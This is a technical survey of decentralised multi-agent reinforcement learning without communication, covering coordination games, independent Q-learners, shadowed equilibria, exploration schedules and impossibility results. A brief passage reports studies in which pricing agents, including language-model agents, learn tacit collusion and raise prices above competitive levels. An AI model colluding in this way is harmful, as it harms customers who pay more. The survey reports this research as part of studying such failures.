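# Decentralised multi-agent learning without communication: coordination failures, inertia and exploration

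## Agents that learn only from their own payoffs

Decentralised multi-agent learning without communication is the study of agents that act repeatedly alongside one another, each adjusting its behaviour using only what happens to itself. The agents may be vehicles in a traffic network, sensors in an array or turbines in a wind farm. They send each other no messages, and no central controller directs them. Most of the field's theorems come from game theory, while most of its experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in both areas find that agents that each learn in a sensible way often settle on a joint choice that is worse for all of them than another they could have made.

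Wind farms are a standard example. A turbine takes energy out of the wind, so the air behind it is slower and more turbulent, and any turbine in that wake produces less. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of simulated wind farms for testing learning methods, cites estimates that wakes reduce the output of large offshore farms by 10 to 20%. Operators can push a wake to one side by turning the rotor away from the wind (its yaw), or change the blade pitch or rotor torque so that the turbine extracts less energy. Each of these reduces the turbine's own output, and the gain goes to the turbines downwind. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (Su, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual strategy is still the greedy one, in which every turbine faces the wind and maximises its own output.

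Engineers cannot calculate better settings because nobody has an accurate model of how the turbines' choices combine into total power, as Shah and Marden (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*. The turbines therefore have to find good settings by trial. If they also share no data, each turbine's control program receives only its own output readings. When output drops, these readings don't show whether the cause was the turbine's own last change of angle, a change made at the same moment by a turbine upwind, or a fall in the wind.

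### Payoffs, welfare and equilibrium

Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which a fixed set of agents plays the same game every round. In each round, all agents simultaneously pick one action each from a finite list, such as five yaw angles for a turbine. Their choices together form the action profile of that round. Each agent then receives a payoff, a number that depends on the whole profile. For a turbine, the natural payoff is the power it has just produced. The welfare of a profile is the sum of all the payoffs, here the total power of the farm, and a profile with the highest welfare is welfare-maximising.

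The model is cruder than a real farm. Wind shifts, and Bizon Monroc and colleagues note that a change at one turbine reaches the turbines downwind only after a significant delay, whereas payoffs in a repeated game respond at once to the current profile and to nothing earlier. (Markov games, which add a state that the agents' actions change, loosen this restriction.)

Two agents with two actions are enough to introduce the remaining terms. Suppose two warehouse robots must meet at loading bay A or B, and each must pick a bay without communicating. In each cell of the table, the first number is robot 1's payoff and the second is robot 2's.

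| | Robot 2 goes to A | Robot 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes to A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot 1 goes to B** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

Both robots receive the same payoff in every cell, so this is a team game, which computer scientists also call a "fully cooperative" or "common interest" game. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses a game with the same structure, with letters in place of the 10 and the 6.

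A Nash equilibrium is an action profile at which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. The table has two, (A, A) and (B, B). A robot that switches alone would see its payoff fall from 10 to 0 at (A, A) and from 6 to 0 at (B, B). Robots at (B, B) would therefore have to switch together to reach the better bay.

A profile is Pareto optimal if no other profile makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Only (A, A) is Pareto optimal here. In a team game, the Pareto-optimal profiles are the ones that maximise welfare, because all agents receive the same payoff. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat observe in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that every Pareto-optimal solution of such a game is also a Nash equilibrium.

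Outside team games, Nash equilibria, Pareto-optimal profiles and welfare-maximising profiles can differ. Shah and Marden give a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 if both play A and 0.2 if both play B. If only one plays B, that player gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is (B, B), which has the lowest welfare, 0.4. The welfare-maximising profile is (A, A), with a total of 1. The profiles in which only one player plays B have a welfare of 0.8, but they are also Pareto optimal because any change would lower the payoff of the player getting 0.8.

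A wind farm that rewards each turbine for its own power is closer to the dilemma than to the loading bays, since a turbine does best for itself by facing the wind, more or less whatever the others do. A designer can turn this into a team game by rewarding every turbine with the farm's total output, as Bizon Monroc and colleagues did in their simulated farms. But someone then has to measure the total and send it to every turbine. Under a strict ban on sharing data, each turbine can observe only its own power, not the welfare the designer cares about.

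### How much an agent can observe

What a learning rule can achieve depends heavily on the information it may use, and theorists classify rules accordingly. Of the usual assumptions, the one that allows the most information goes back to Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics*. They call a rule uncoupled if an agent's behaviour may depend on its own payoff function and on how everyone has been playing, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) assumes that each agent observes every action that every agent takes. Under such a rule, robot 1 knows its own half of the payoff table from the start. If it goes to A and sees robot 2 at B, it can work out that going to B would have paid 6, but not whether robot 2 is content with B. As Hart and Mas-Colell stress, no player can therefore recognise a Nash equilibrium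 alone, because each can check only that it has no better reply itself.

An agent may instead see everyone's actions without knowing its own payoff function. It must then learn its payoffs from experience, one cell of the table per round, so it does not know its payoff for (B, B) until both robots have chosen B.

The poorest case is the one that matters for turbines that share no data. A completely uncoupled rule uses only the agent's own past actions and payoffs. In symbols, if aᵢ(t) is agent i's action in round t and uᵢ(t) its payoff, the probabilities pᵢ(t) with which it picks its next action must have the form

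pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ( aᵢ(1), uᵢ(1), …, aᵢ(t−1), uᵢ(t−1) )

for some fixed function Fᵢ. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, grants the agent one further item, the list of its own available actions. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, compares the game to a black box: the agent puts in an action, a payoff comes out, and the agent does not even know how many others are playing. A robot in this position that goes to A twice and receives 10 and then 0 has no way to tell whether its partner went elsewhere, whether bay A pays erratically, or whether it has a partner at all. It also cannot check that its current action is a best reply, except by trying the alternatives and hoping that nobody else moves in the meantime.

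Terminology varies between literatures, which can mislead readers. Some authors write "payoff-based" for "completely uncoupled", and "uncoupled" itself now sometimes covers a different arrangement. In *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026), a player learns after each round what each of its actions would have earned against the others' current strategies, without seeing those strategies. A turbine gets far less information, because its power meter gives only one number, for the setting the turbine actually used.

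### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier drew the corresponding line within reinforcement learning. An independent learner learns from its own actions and payoffs and treats the other agents as part of its environment. A joint-action learner observes what the others did and learns a value for each action profile. Both can use Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth and corrects it after every try. When the agent plays a and receives the payoff r, the update is

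Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · r

where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. With α = 0.1 and a current estimate of 3, a payoff of 10 raises the estimate to 3.7 and a payoff of 0 lowers it to 2.7. If the agents' situation also changes from round to round, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and adds what it expects to earn afterwards:

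Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · maxᵤ Q(s′, u) )

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the agent's own actions u, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much later payoffs count. For a single agent in a fixed environment, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and lowers α slowly enough. An environment with other learners is not fixed, so the convergence proof no longer applies.

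An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another was better, so it needs some exploration. Two schemes are common. Under ε-greedy exploration the agent picks a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest estimate, so that it keeps sampling everything at a steady rate, including actions that look terrible. Under softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, it picks action a with probability

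e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σᵤ e^(Q(u)/τ)

so that actions with nearly equal estimates get nearly equal chances and poor ones get few. The temperature τ sets how sharp the preference is. Take a robot with estimates of 3 for bay A and 4.2 for bay B. At τ = 1 it goes to B about 77% of the time, and at τ = 10 only 53%. The ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 would send it to B 95% of the time, and would do the same if the estimates were 3 and 300. With either scheme, designers often reduce exploration as learning goes on, so that the agents eventually settle.

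One argument for independent learning is that it requires storing fewer values. Matignon and colleagues give the example of seven agents with six actions each. In each state, an independent learner needs six values, or 42 across all seven agents, while a joint-action learner needs one for each of the 6⁷ = 279,936 action profiles. An eighth agent would raise the independent learners' total to 48 and multiply the joint-action learner's count by six.

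The larger table helps less than one might expect. A joint-action learner still controls only its own action, so it has to convert its values for profiles into values for actions. Claus and Boutilier's learner does this by counting how often the others have played each action. If robot 2 has gone to A in three rounds out of ten, robot 1 values A at 0.3 × 10 = 3 and B at 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. An independent learner that averages its payoffs arrives at roughly the same two numbers. Claus and Boutilier tested both kinds of learner, with softmax exploration and a falling temperature, on a version of the game in which both meeting points pay 10. Over 100 trials the independent learners coordinated quickly, on each of the two equilibria about half the time, and the joint-action learners did only somewhat better. Exploration had to favour the action with the higher estimated value. If the independent learners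 had kept choosing at random, both actions would have averaged 5 and neither agent would have had a reason to prefer one.

Those were tiny games with tables of values. Current systems usually use neural networks instead of tables, but the distinction remains. WFCRL includes one method in which every turbine runs its own copy of a standard learning algorithm, and another in which the turbines train with a shared network that evaluates farm-wide data. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, classifies independent Q-learning as "decentralized training and execution". By contrast, in centralised training for decentralised execution, agents pool information while they learn and act alone afterwards.

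### Why agents go without communication

Agents that could talk would coordinate more easily, and the two robots would need only one message. The reasons for doing without communication are mostly practical. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) list bandwidth, latency and privacy as obstacles to collecting global information in large systems. They add that in off-road robotics and search and rescue, cluttered terrain and unreliable links leave agents with short-range contact at best. They let neighbouring agents talk to one another, and call this approach distributed to distinguish it from purely decentralised learning, which uses no messages. Watching the other agents instead is also difficult, since a robot would have to recognise their actions through its own sensors. In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent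 Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, Rogalski and Welikala (2026) train agents that share no information. They cite lower overhead as the benefit, but concede that coordination becomes harder and that such methods lack convergence guarantees.

The argument is weaker than it looks for wind farms, because modern farms already log their turbines' data centrally. Su and colleagues trained a controller for a whole farm from a fixed set of such records. That turbines share no data is therefore a modelling assumption, and a designer with a good network should ask whether it is needed. The assumption is easiest to defend where data exist but arrive late. Bizon Monroc and colleagues assume that an estimate of the wind entering the farm exists but might not reach the turbines in real time. A rule that needs no messages also keeps working when the network fails.

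An engineer can install the same learning rule on every turbine in advance, because the ban on communication applies only during play. Shah and Marden note that nearly all existing results for completely uncoupled rules require every agent to follow the same algorithm. The engineer may also have to give the turbines the same constants. The rule that Shah and Marden examine needs payoffs on a common scale from 0 to 1, and its exploration rate contains an exponent at least as large as the number of agents. To set that exponent, the engineer must know the number of turbines or an upper limit on it. No turbine could work out that number from its own payoffs.

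## Identifying why independent learners miscoordinate

Two warehouse robots that keep meeting at the worse loading bay may never have tried the better one in the same round, or one may have given up on it after the other went elsewhere. These problems need different fixes, but we can't tell them apart from the robots' payoffs alone. Matignon and colleagues group the possible causes of miscoordination into five types and warn that the list may be incomplete. They consider only team games, where no agent gains at another's expense, so any failure comes from the learning rather than the incentives.

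### Several equally good profiles

Claus and Boutilier introduced the penalty game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. Both agents receive the payoff in the cell for their joint action, where k is a penalty of zero or less.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

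Both (a, a) and (c, c) maximise welfare. An agent can therefore learn, correctly, that a and c are its best actions and still miscoordinate, because the agents receive k if one plays a and the other plays c. Matignon and colleagues call two such equilibria incompatible because the payoff drops if one agent plays its part of one equilibrium while the others play their parts of the other. If k were 10, every combination of a and c would yield 10, and the agents would not need to coordinate on either equilibrium.

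If agents chose between two such profiles by tossing coins, two agents would match half the time, and ten would all match about once in 512 rounds. Learning does far better because an accidental match at (a, a) raises both agents' estimates of a, making another match more likely. When Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials with k = 0, plain Q-learning agents ended at a best profile in every trial. The researchers had tuned the exploration for this game, but the result suggests that incompatible equilibria alone seldom prevent two learners from coordinating.

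Training the agents several times reveals this cause. The runs end at different best profiles, and an agent from one run fails when paired with a partner from another.

### Payoffs that shift during learning

An independent learner estimates what each of its actions is worth, but that worth depends on what everyone else is doing. In round t, the average payoff to agent i from action aᵢ is

Vᵢ(aᵢ, t) = Σ u(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Πⱼ pⱼ(aⱼ, t)

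where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, the sum runs over all their combinations, and pⱼ(aⱼ, t) is the probability that agent j picks aⱼ in that round. The payoff table u stays the same throughout. The probabilities change because the other agents are learning too, and theorists call the result non-stationarity.

In the loading bay example, if robot 2 goes to A with probability q, bay A is worth 10q to robot 1 and bay B is worth 6(1 − q), so A is the better choice once q exceeds 0.375. Robot 1's earlier estimates, 3 for A and 4.2 for B, were correct for q = 0.3. If robot 2 then starts going to A half the time, the true values become 5 and 3, and robot 1 ranks the bays wrongly until it has sampled them again. Meanwhile, robot 1's continued trips to B lower robot 2's estimate of A, so robot 2 may start going to A less often again.

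To test whether an agent's estimates drift because the other agents are learning, a designer can freeze the others' policies and let that agent continue learning. The frozen agents form a fixed environment, even if they still explore, so its estimates should settle. If they settle in this test but drift when every agent learns, the other agents' learning is causing the drift.

Payoffs can also vary because the game itself is random. In one of the test games that Matignon and colleagues use, the best profile always pays 11, while a second profile pays 14 or 0 with equal chance, 7 on average. An agent that receives 0 cannot tell whether chance or its partner's action caused it. Averaging the payoffs works reasonably well if the partner's behaviour stays fixed. The difficulty arises when random payoffs combine with the other causes of miscoordination, because an agent that learns to ignore low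 payoffs as its partner's fault will also ignore the zeros and value the second profile at 14.

To separate randomness in the game from the agents' behaviour, an engineer can turn exploration off, fix every agent's action and replay the game many times. Any variation that remains comes from the game. On a wind farm, this would mean holding every yaw angle fixed and recording how much the power changes with the wind.

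### Noise from other agents' exploration

Each agent has to explore, and each exploratory action changes the payoffs of all the others. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given round is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If two agents each explore 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given round is just under 10%. With ten agents it is 40%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. Even when one of the ten plays its own part perfectly, there is a 37% chance in each round that at least one of the other nine is exploring. Reducing the group's figure to 10% would require each of the ten to explore only about 1% of the time, and each would then need far longer to try all its actions.

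The damage from a partner's exploration depends on the learning rate. Suppose that in the penalty game with k = −100, both agents have settled at (a, a), with an estimate of 10 for a and about 0 for b. Agent 2 then tries c once, and agent 1 receives −100. At a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1's estimate of a falls from 10 to −1, below its estimate of b, so it switches to b. Yet a is still the better action. If agent 2 explores 10% of the time, a is worth 6 on average and b almost nothing. Agent 2, back at a, now earns 0 because its partner is playing b, and its own estimate of a starts to fall. A learning rate of 0.01 would have left agent 1's estimate at 8.9 and the pair in place, but the agents would learn ten times more slowly. Matignon and colleagues suggest a learning rate of about 0.1 when the group's combined exploration is also about 0.1. The example shows that this rule of thumb fails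 when the penalty is large enough.

More agents make the problem worse, as Matignon and colleagues showed with a penalty game for two to five agents. The best profiles, in which at least half the agents play a and the rest play c, give a reward of 10, but everyone loses 100 if too few agents play a. A second group of equilibria, built around b, gives 2. Plain Q-learning found a best profile in every trial at every group size. When the second group gave 12 or 6 at random instead of 2, Q-learning succeeded in 100% of trials with two agents, 98% with three, 6% with four and 10% with five, even though the larger groups had many more rounds to learn in. The random rewards also raised the second group's average from 2 to 9, so noise may not explain the whole drop.

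In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) studied 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperation collapsed as they increased exploration, most severely where the payoffs favoured defection most. Unlike independent learners in a team game, each agent gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever its neighbours do, and all 900 agents trained a single neural network. When Weng and Lee divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, the collapse became milder, so sharing one network caused part of it.

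Two symptoms point to this cause. The agents' choices score well when exploration is off for all of them, but keep changing during training. Results also get worse as the number of agents grows while ε stays the same.

### The climbing game and shadowed equilibria

The remaining cause is the hardest to escape. Claus and Boutilier illustrated it with the climbing game, another team game with three actions each.

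| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best profile is (a, a), which pays 11. The other equilibrium, (b, b), pays 7. At the start neither agent knows anything, so both choose more or less at random, and agent 1's three actions earn on average

- a: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
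- b: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

Agent 1's action in the best profile looks like its worst. Agent 2's payoffs run down the columns and average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so c looks best to it as well. Both agents learn to play c, and their estimates are correct, because c is the best choice against a random partner.

Agent 1 will prefer a only if agent 2 plays it often. Suppose agent 2 plays a with probability p and splits the rest evenly between b and c. Agent 1's expected payoff is then 11p − 15(1 − p) from a and 2.5(1 − p) from c, so a is better only when p exceeds 17.5/28.5, or about 61%. For agent 2 to prefer a, agent 1 would have to play it about 65% of the time. Each agent plays a far less often than this while its own estimate of a is negative, so neither gives the other a reason to start playing it.

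Matignon and colleagues describe (a, a) as a shadowed equilibrium. Another profile shadows an equilibrium if the worst payoff from one agent deviating alone is lower at the equilibrium than at that profile. This worst payoff is −30 at (a, a) and (b, b) but 0 at (c, c), so (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it isn't an equilibrium itself. Other researchers call this effect relative overgeneralisation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a three-action example with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4, in which greedy independent learners choose the one worth 4.

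The pair does not stay at (c, c), because agent 1 can get 6 instead of 5 by moving to b. Agent 1 has to discover this by exploring while agent 2 keeps playing c. If agent 2 strays too often, the −30 at (b, a) outweighs the gain. With agent 2's other choices split evenly, b beats c for agent 1 only if agent 2 plays c more than 92% of the time. Once agent 1 has moved, agent 2 can get 7 instead of 6 by following it to b. By the same calculation, this is better on average only if agent 1 plays b more than about 95% of the time. Claus and Boutilier plotted a simulation in which play settled at (c, c), one agent moved to b, the other followed, and the two stayed at (b, b).

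The climb is slow because each step benefits an agent only when its partner rarely explores, but an agent that rarely explores takes a long time to discover the step. Claus and Boutilier add that the learning rate has usually fallen by then, so the agents need even more evidence to overturn their early estimates.

At (b, b), neither agent gains by switching alone. Agent 1 would get −30 from a and 0 from c, and agent 2 would get −30 from a and 6 from c. They can do better only if both switch to a in the same round. If each agent explores 10% of the time and picks among the three actions at random when it does, both try a together about once in 900 rounds. Over 900 rounds, agent 1 tries a about 30 times and agent 2 plays b in about 28 of them, so agent 1's estimate of a stays near −28. Inertia would not help, because neither agent has a reason to leave (b, b).

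Claus and Boutilier state a theorem, with the proof only sketched, that learners of this kind end up at an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if exploration and the learning rate both fade suitably. With the best settings they could find, Matignon and colleagues got plain Q-learning to finish at (a, a) in 16% of 500 trials. Learners that mostly ignore bad payoffs do much better on this game. The game is still used as a test. *QSIM* (2026) includes a relabelled version and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at safer profiles.

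The penalty game contains the same trap when k is below −8. Against a random partner, a and c are each worth (10 + k)/3 and b is worth 2/3, so b then looks best. Under the formal definition, (b, b) shadows the best profiles for any negative k, including values too mild to mislead a learner at the start. Claus and Boutilier varied k between 0 and −100 and found that the agents reached a best profile less often as the penalty grew. They plotted this only for joint-action learners but report the same pattern for independent ones.

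Agents caught in this trap end at the same mediocre profile run after run, with very low value estimates for their actions in the best profile. A designer with a simulator can confirm the diagnosis by starting the agents at the best known profile, with value estimates that match its payoff. If they stay there but never reach it on their own, it is a shadowed equilibrium. In the climbing game, for example, agents started at (a, a) with moderate exploration and a low learning rate will stay there, because a remains agent 1's best action as long as agent 2 plays it more than 61% of the time.

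### How fast exploration fades

Designers usually reduce exploration over time so that the agents settle, and Matignon and colleagues tested how much the speed of this reduction matters. They had two plain Q-learners play the penalty game with k = −100 for 3,000 rounds, using softmax exploration with a temperature that shrank by a constant factor every round. They ran 1,000 trials for each of seven schedules and counted how often the agents' highest-rated actions formed a best profile at the end. The third column is calculated from the first two.

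| Starting temperature | Factor per round | Rounds until the temperature is below 1 | Trials ending at a best profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | about 80 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | about 850 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | about 1,700 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | about 2,800 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | not reached | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | about 1,240 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | about 920 | 84.8% |

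With 1,000 trials per schedule, chance could explain differences of only a few points. Success depended heavily on the factor but hardly at all on the starting temperature. At a factor of 0.995, all three starting temperatures gave about 85% success. At 0.9, the agents stopped exploring after about 80 rounds, before they had learned much. Success peaked at 0.997, where the temperature fell below 1 shortly before the last round. At 0.998, the temperature was still about 12 at the end, higher than the best payoff in the game, so the agents were probably still settling.

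A designer could not have chosen the best factor from the payoff table alone, because it also depends on the number of rounds. Matignon and colleagues conclude that choosing a schedule takes a detailed understanding of the algorithm and must be repeated for each task. Tuning the schedule also doesn't work for every game, since their 16% on the climbing game came from a tuned schedule. The results suggest a quick diagnostic test. If a small change in the schedule moves the success rate by twenty points, exploration is at least part of the problem.

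### When independent Q-learning coordinates and when it collapses

Recent experiments test independent Q-learners in games with many states, where nobody can list the equilibria and the five causes are harder to separate. In Yamaguchi (2025), *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents moved to a single goal on square grids between 8 and 32 cells wide. Agents filled between 3% and 50% of the cells, and each of the 19 combinations of size and density was run with 50 random seeds and up to 1,500 episodes of training. A trial succeeded only if every agent reached the goal. Success was high on small, sparsely filled grids and fell almost to zero as density rose. A fragile region lay between these extremes. Sixteen agents on a 16 × 16 grid learned smoothly, while 18 agents on a 24 × 24 grid repeatedly learned to coordinate and then lost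 the ability.

Yamaguchi attributes the instability to non-stationarity, which the study measures by the variation in Q-learning update errors. Exploration by other agents could produce some of the same variation. Each agent's exploration rate had fallen to 1% well before the end of training, but the 32 × 32 grid at 25% density holds 256 agents. The chance that at least one explores at any given step is therefore 92%, compared with 2% for two agents on the smallest grid. The agents also trained one shared network from pooled experience, so they were independent only when acting.

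The network normally received a label identifying the agent it was acting for. When Yamaguchi removed the labels, the update errors varied much less, which should indicate a more stable environment, but no coordinated region appeared at any density. Agents that all behave alike can also produce steady estimates, so a designer cannot infer coordination from steady estimates alone.

In *Quantum Frog* (2026), two players with a shared goal have to get through traffic. With one or two cars, independent Q-learners with neural networks succeeded together 32 to 34 percentage points less often than players trained jointly. Yet with one car, the best independent run reached 79%, against a typical 75% for joint training. Comparing a best run with a typical result favours the independent learners, but it shows that they could represent a good joint policy and usually failed to find it. With five or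 six cars, even well-coordinated players mostly failed because the game was too hard.

Total payoffs can completely hide miscoordination. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had 2 to 10 agents compete for one prize per episode. An agent that reached it alone received 100, several that arrived together each got a small share, and if all the agents arrived together, none got anything. Taking turns was best for the group. Each agent had its own Q-table and could not send messages. Exploration fell steadily from 90% to 0.4% over 1,000 to 385,281 episodes, depending on the number of agents.

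The usual fairness score, the lowest total reward divided by the highest, often exceeded 0.9. But on the main measure of turn-taking, the trained agents scored 34% to 74% below agents that acted at random. With three agents, Q-learning scored 0.134, a neural-network version 0.126 and random play 0.359, where 1 means perfect rotation. On a stricter measure, which credits only prizes won alone, agents that could not remember the last winner scored 20% below random play with two agents and 92% below it with ten. Any order of turns works equally well, so although this is not a team game, the agents face a choice between incompatible solutions similar to the one in the penalty game, but with many more options.

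In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026), central Q-learning, in which each team keeps one table over its members' joint actions, produced no more coordination than independent Q-learning. This suggests that independence itself was not the obstacle. Two predators chased two prey on 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids, with 200,000 training episodes and ten seeds per condition. On the small grid, trained predators ended up at the same capture more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of method and setting. However, when one predator was replaced with a random partner to test whether the pair gained from hunting together, only two of the 24 combinations showed a gain. None did on the larger grid. One predator could catch a prey alone, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require cooperation.

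The same experiment revealed a problem outside the five causes. On the larger grid, independent learners rated an action they had never tried highest in 51% to 82% of their visits to a state. All estimates began at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best and tied with one another. The usual code breaks ties by taking the first action listed, here a move to the right, so agents that share this rule tend to move together. This looked like teamwork on one measure, but the predators did not catch more prey as a pair. When Atif and colleagues made the independent learners break ties at random, as the central learners already did, the ranking of the two methods reversed in four of six settings. They recommend counting how often agents choose actions they have never tried, which takes little effort and shows whether the agents have enough experience for other diagnoses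 to be meaningful.

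## Deciding what to aim for, and whether it can be guaranteed

Agents that settle at (b, b) in the climbing game miss the best payoff, 11, but they have reached a Nash equilibrium. Whether that is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Researchers prove guarantees for three different aims:

- reaching any Nash equilibrium
- reaching the best Nash equilibrium, meaning the one with the highest welfare
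- reaching the highest welfare, whether or not the profile is an equilibrium

In a team game, the best equilibrium also has the highest possible welfare, because no agent can gain by leaving a profile that gives everyone the highest payoff in the table. But in Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium has a welfare of 0.4, while welfare would be 1 if both players chose A.

The higher total is less secure. When both players choose A, each could raise its own payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by switching alone, so they stay only if both follow a rule that passes up this gain. An engineer who installs the software on every turbine can count on them to follow such a rule. If the agents belong to different owners, the best equilibrium is usually the safer target.

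Welfare also counts only the payoffs of the learning agents. If they are pricing programs for rival shops, their payoffs are profits and customers' interests are not counted, so the highest-welfare profile is the set of prices a cartel would choose.

In simulated markets, independent Q-learners can learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, although *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of these prices depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe. Q-learners often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes language models as more plausible pricing agents because they need no costly training for each market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose where both of two local rivals had adopted pricing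 software, but not where only one had. Margins alone do not show how the software arrived at its prices. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), some families of learning algorithm provably reach the competitive equilibrium, while others tend towards higher prices, either because they learn to retaliate or because of statistical errors.

### Why no rule finds the highest welfare in every game

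Marden, Young and Pao (2014), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, give a small game in which every completely uncoupled rule fails. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Row agent plays B** | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 |

Welfare is highest, at 1, when both play B. But the row agent gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, whatever the column agent does. Under a completely uncoupled rule, the row agent therefore behaves as it would if it were alone and choosing between 1/2 and 1/4.

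Suppose some rule reached the highest welfare nearly all the time in every game. An agent playing alone would have to play A nearly all the time, because A gives a higher payoff. The row agent would then also play A nearly all the time in the table, where the highest welfare requires B, so no such rule exists.

The argument also holds when both games have two agents. Suppose that in the second game the column agent is present but always receives 0. The highest welfare then requires the row agent to play A. If the row agent plays A in a share f of all rounds, play is at the best profile at most f of the time in this game and at most 1 − f of the time in the first. The rule therefore misses the highest welfare at least half the time in at least one of the two games. Randomness and a longer memory don't help, because neither gives the row agent any information about the column agent's payoffs.

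Observing the other agent's actions could help. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that if a rule may change over time, a player can signal its payoff function through its actions in the opening rounds, which in effect removes the restriction to uncoupled rules. The column agent could signal its 3/4 this way, and the row agent could then accept 1/4 for the sake of the total. The impossibility therefore applies to completely uncoupled rules, under which the row agent cannot see the signal.

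An upwind turbine in a wind farm is in much the same position as the row agent, because its own power meter shows almost nothing of what happens downwind.

Marden, Young and Pao exclude such games with a condition called interdependence, which requires that every proper subset of agents can change the payoff of at least one agent outside it. Formally, for every profile a and every non-empty proper subset J of the agents, there must be an agent i outside J and alternative actions a′ for the members of J such that

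uᵢ(a′_J, a_−J) ≠ uᵢ(a_J, a_−J)

where a_−J stands for the actions of everyone outside J. The loading-bay game is interdependent, since either robot can always change the other's payoff by switching bays. So is the prisoner's dilemma. The game in the table is not, because the column agent on its own is a subset that cannot affect the row agent. Four turbines in two distant pairs also fail the test, since neither pair can affect the other. Each pair might still find its own best settings, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. In interdependent games, a rule with two moods can keep play at the highest-welfare profile most of the time.

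The row agent's ignorance does no harm if the designer only wants an equilibrium. The row agent's best action is always A, and the column agent's best reply is also A. The game's only equilibrium is therefore (A, A), which has a welfare of 3/4.

### What theorists have proved about reaching an equilibrium

In the equilibria so far, each agent plays one definite action. These are called pure equilibria, and some games have none. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent picks its actions at random with fixed probabilities, and no agent can raise its average payoff by changing its own probabilities.

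Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents that adjust their probabilities smoothly in continuous time. Their rules are uncoupled and deterministic, and use no memory beyond everyone's current probabilities. They proved that no such rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even within a set of nearly identical games that each have exactly one equilibrium.

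One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players with two actions each, and each player wants to mismatch the next one in a circle. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. Suppose player 1 drifts to choosing one action 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. These probabilities are the equilibrium of a slightly different game with the same payoffs for player 1, so player 1 must stand still there. It cannot tell the two games apart, so it must also stand still in the original game, and its drift goes uncorrected. The same holds for the other two players, so the diagonal entries are all zero in the matrix that describes how small deviations evolve. Their definition of convergence requires all the eigenvalues of this matrix to have negative real parts, which is impossible because the eigenvalues add up to zero.

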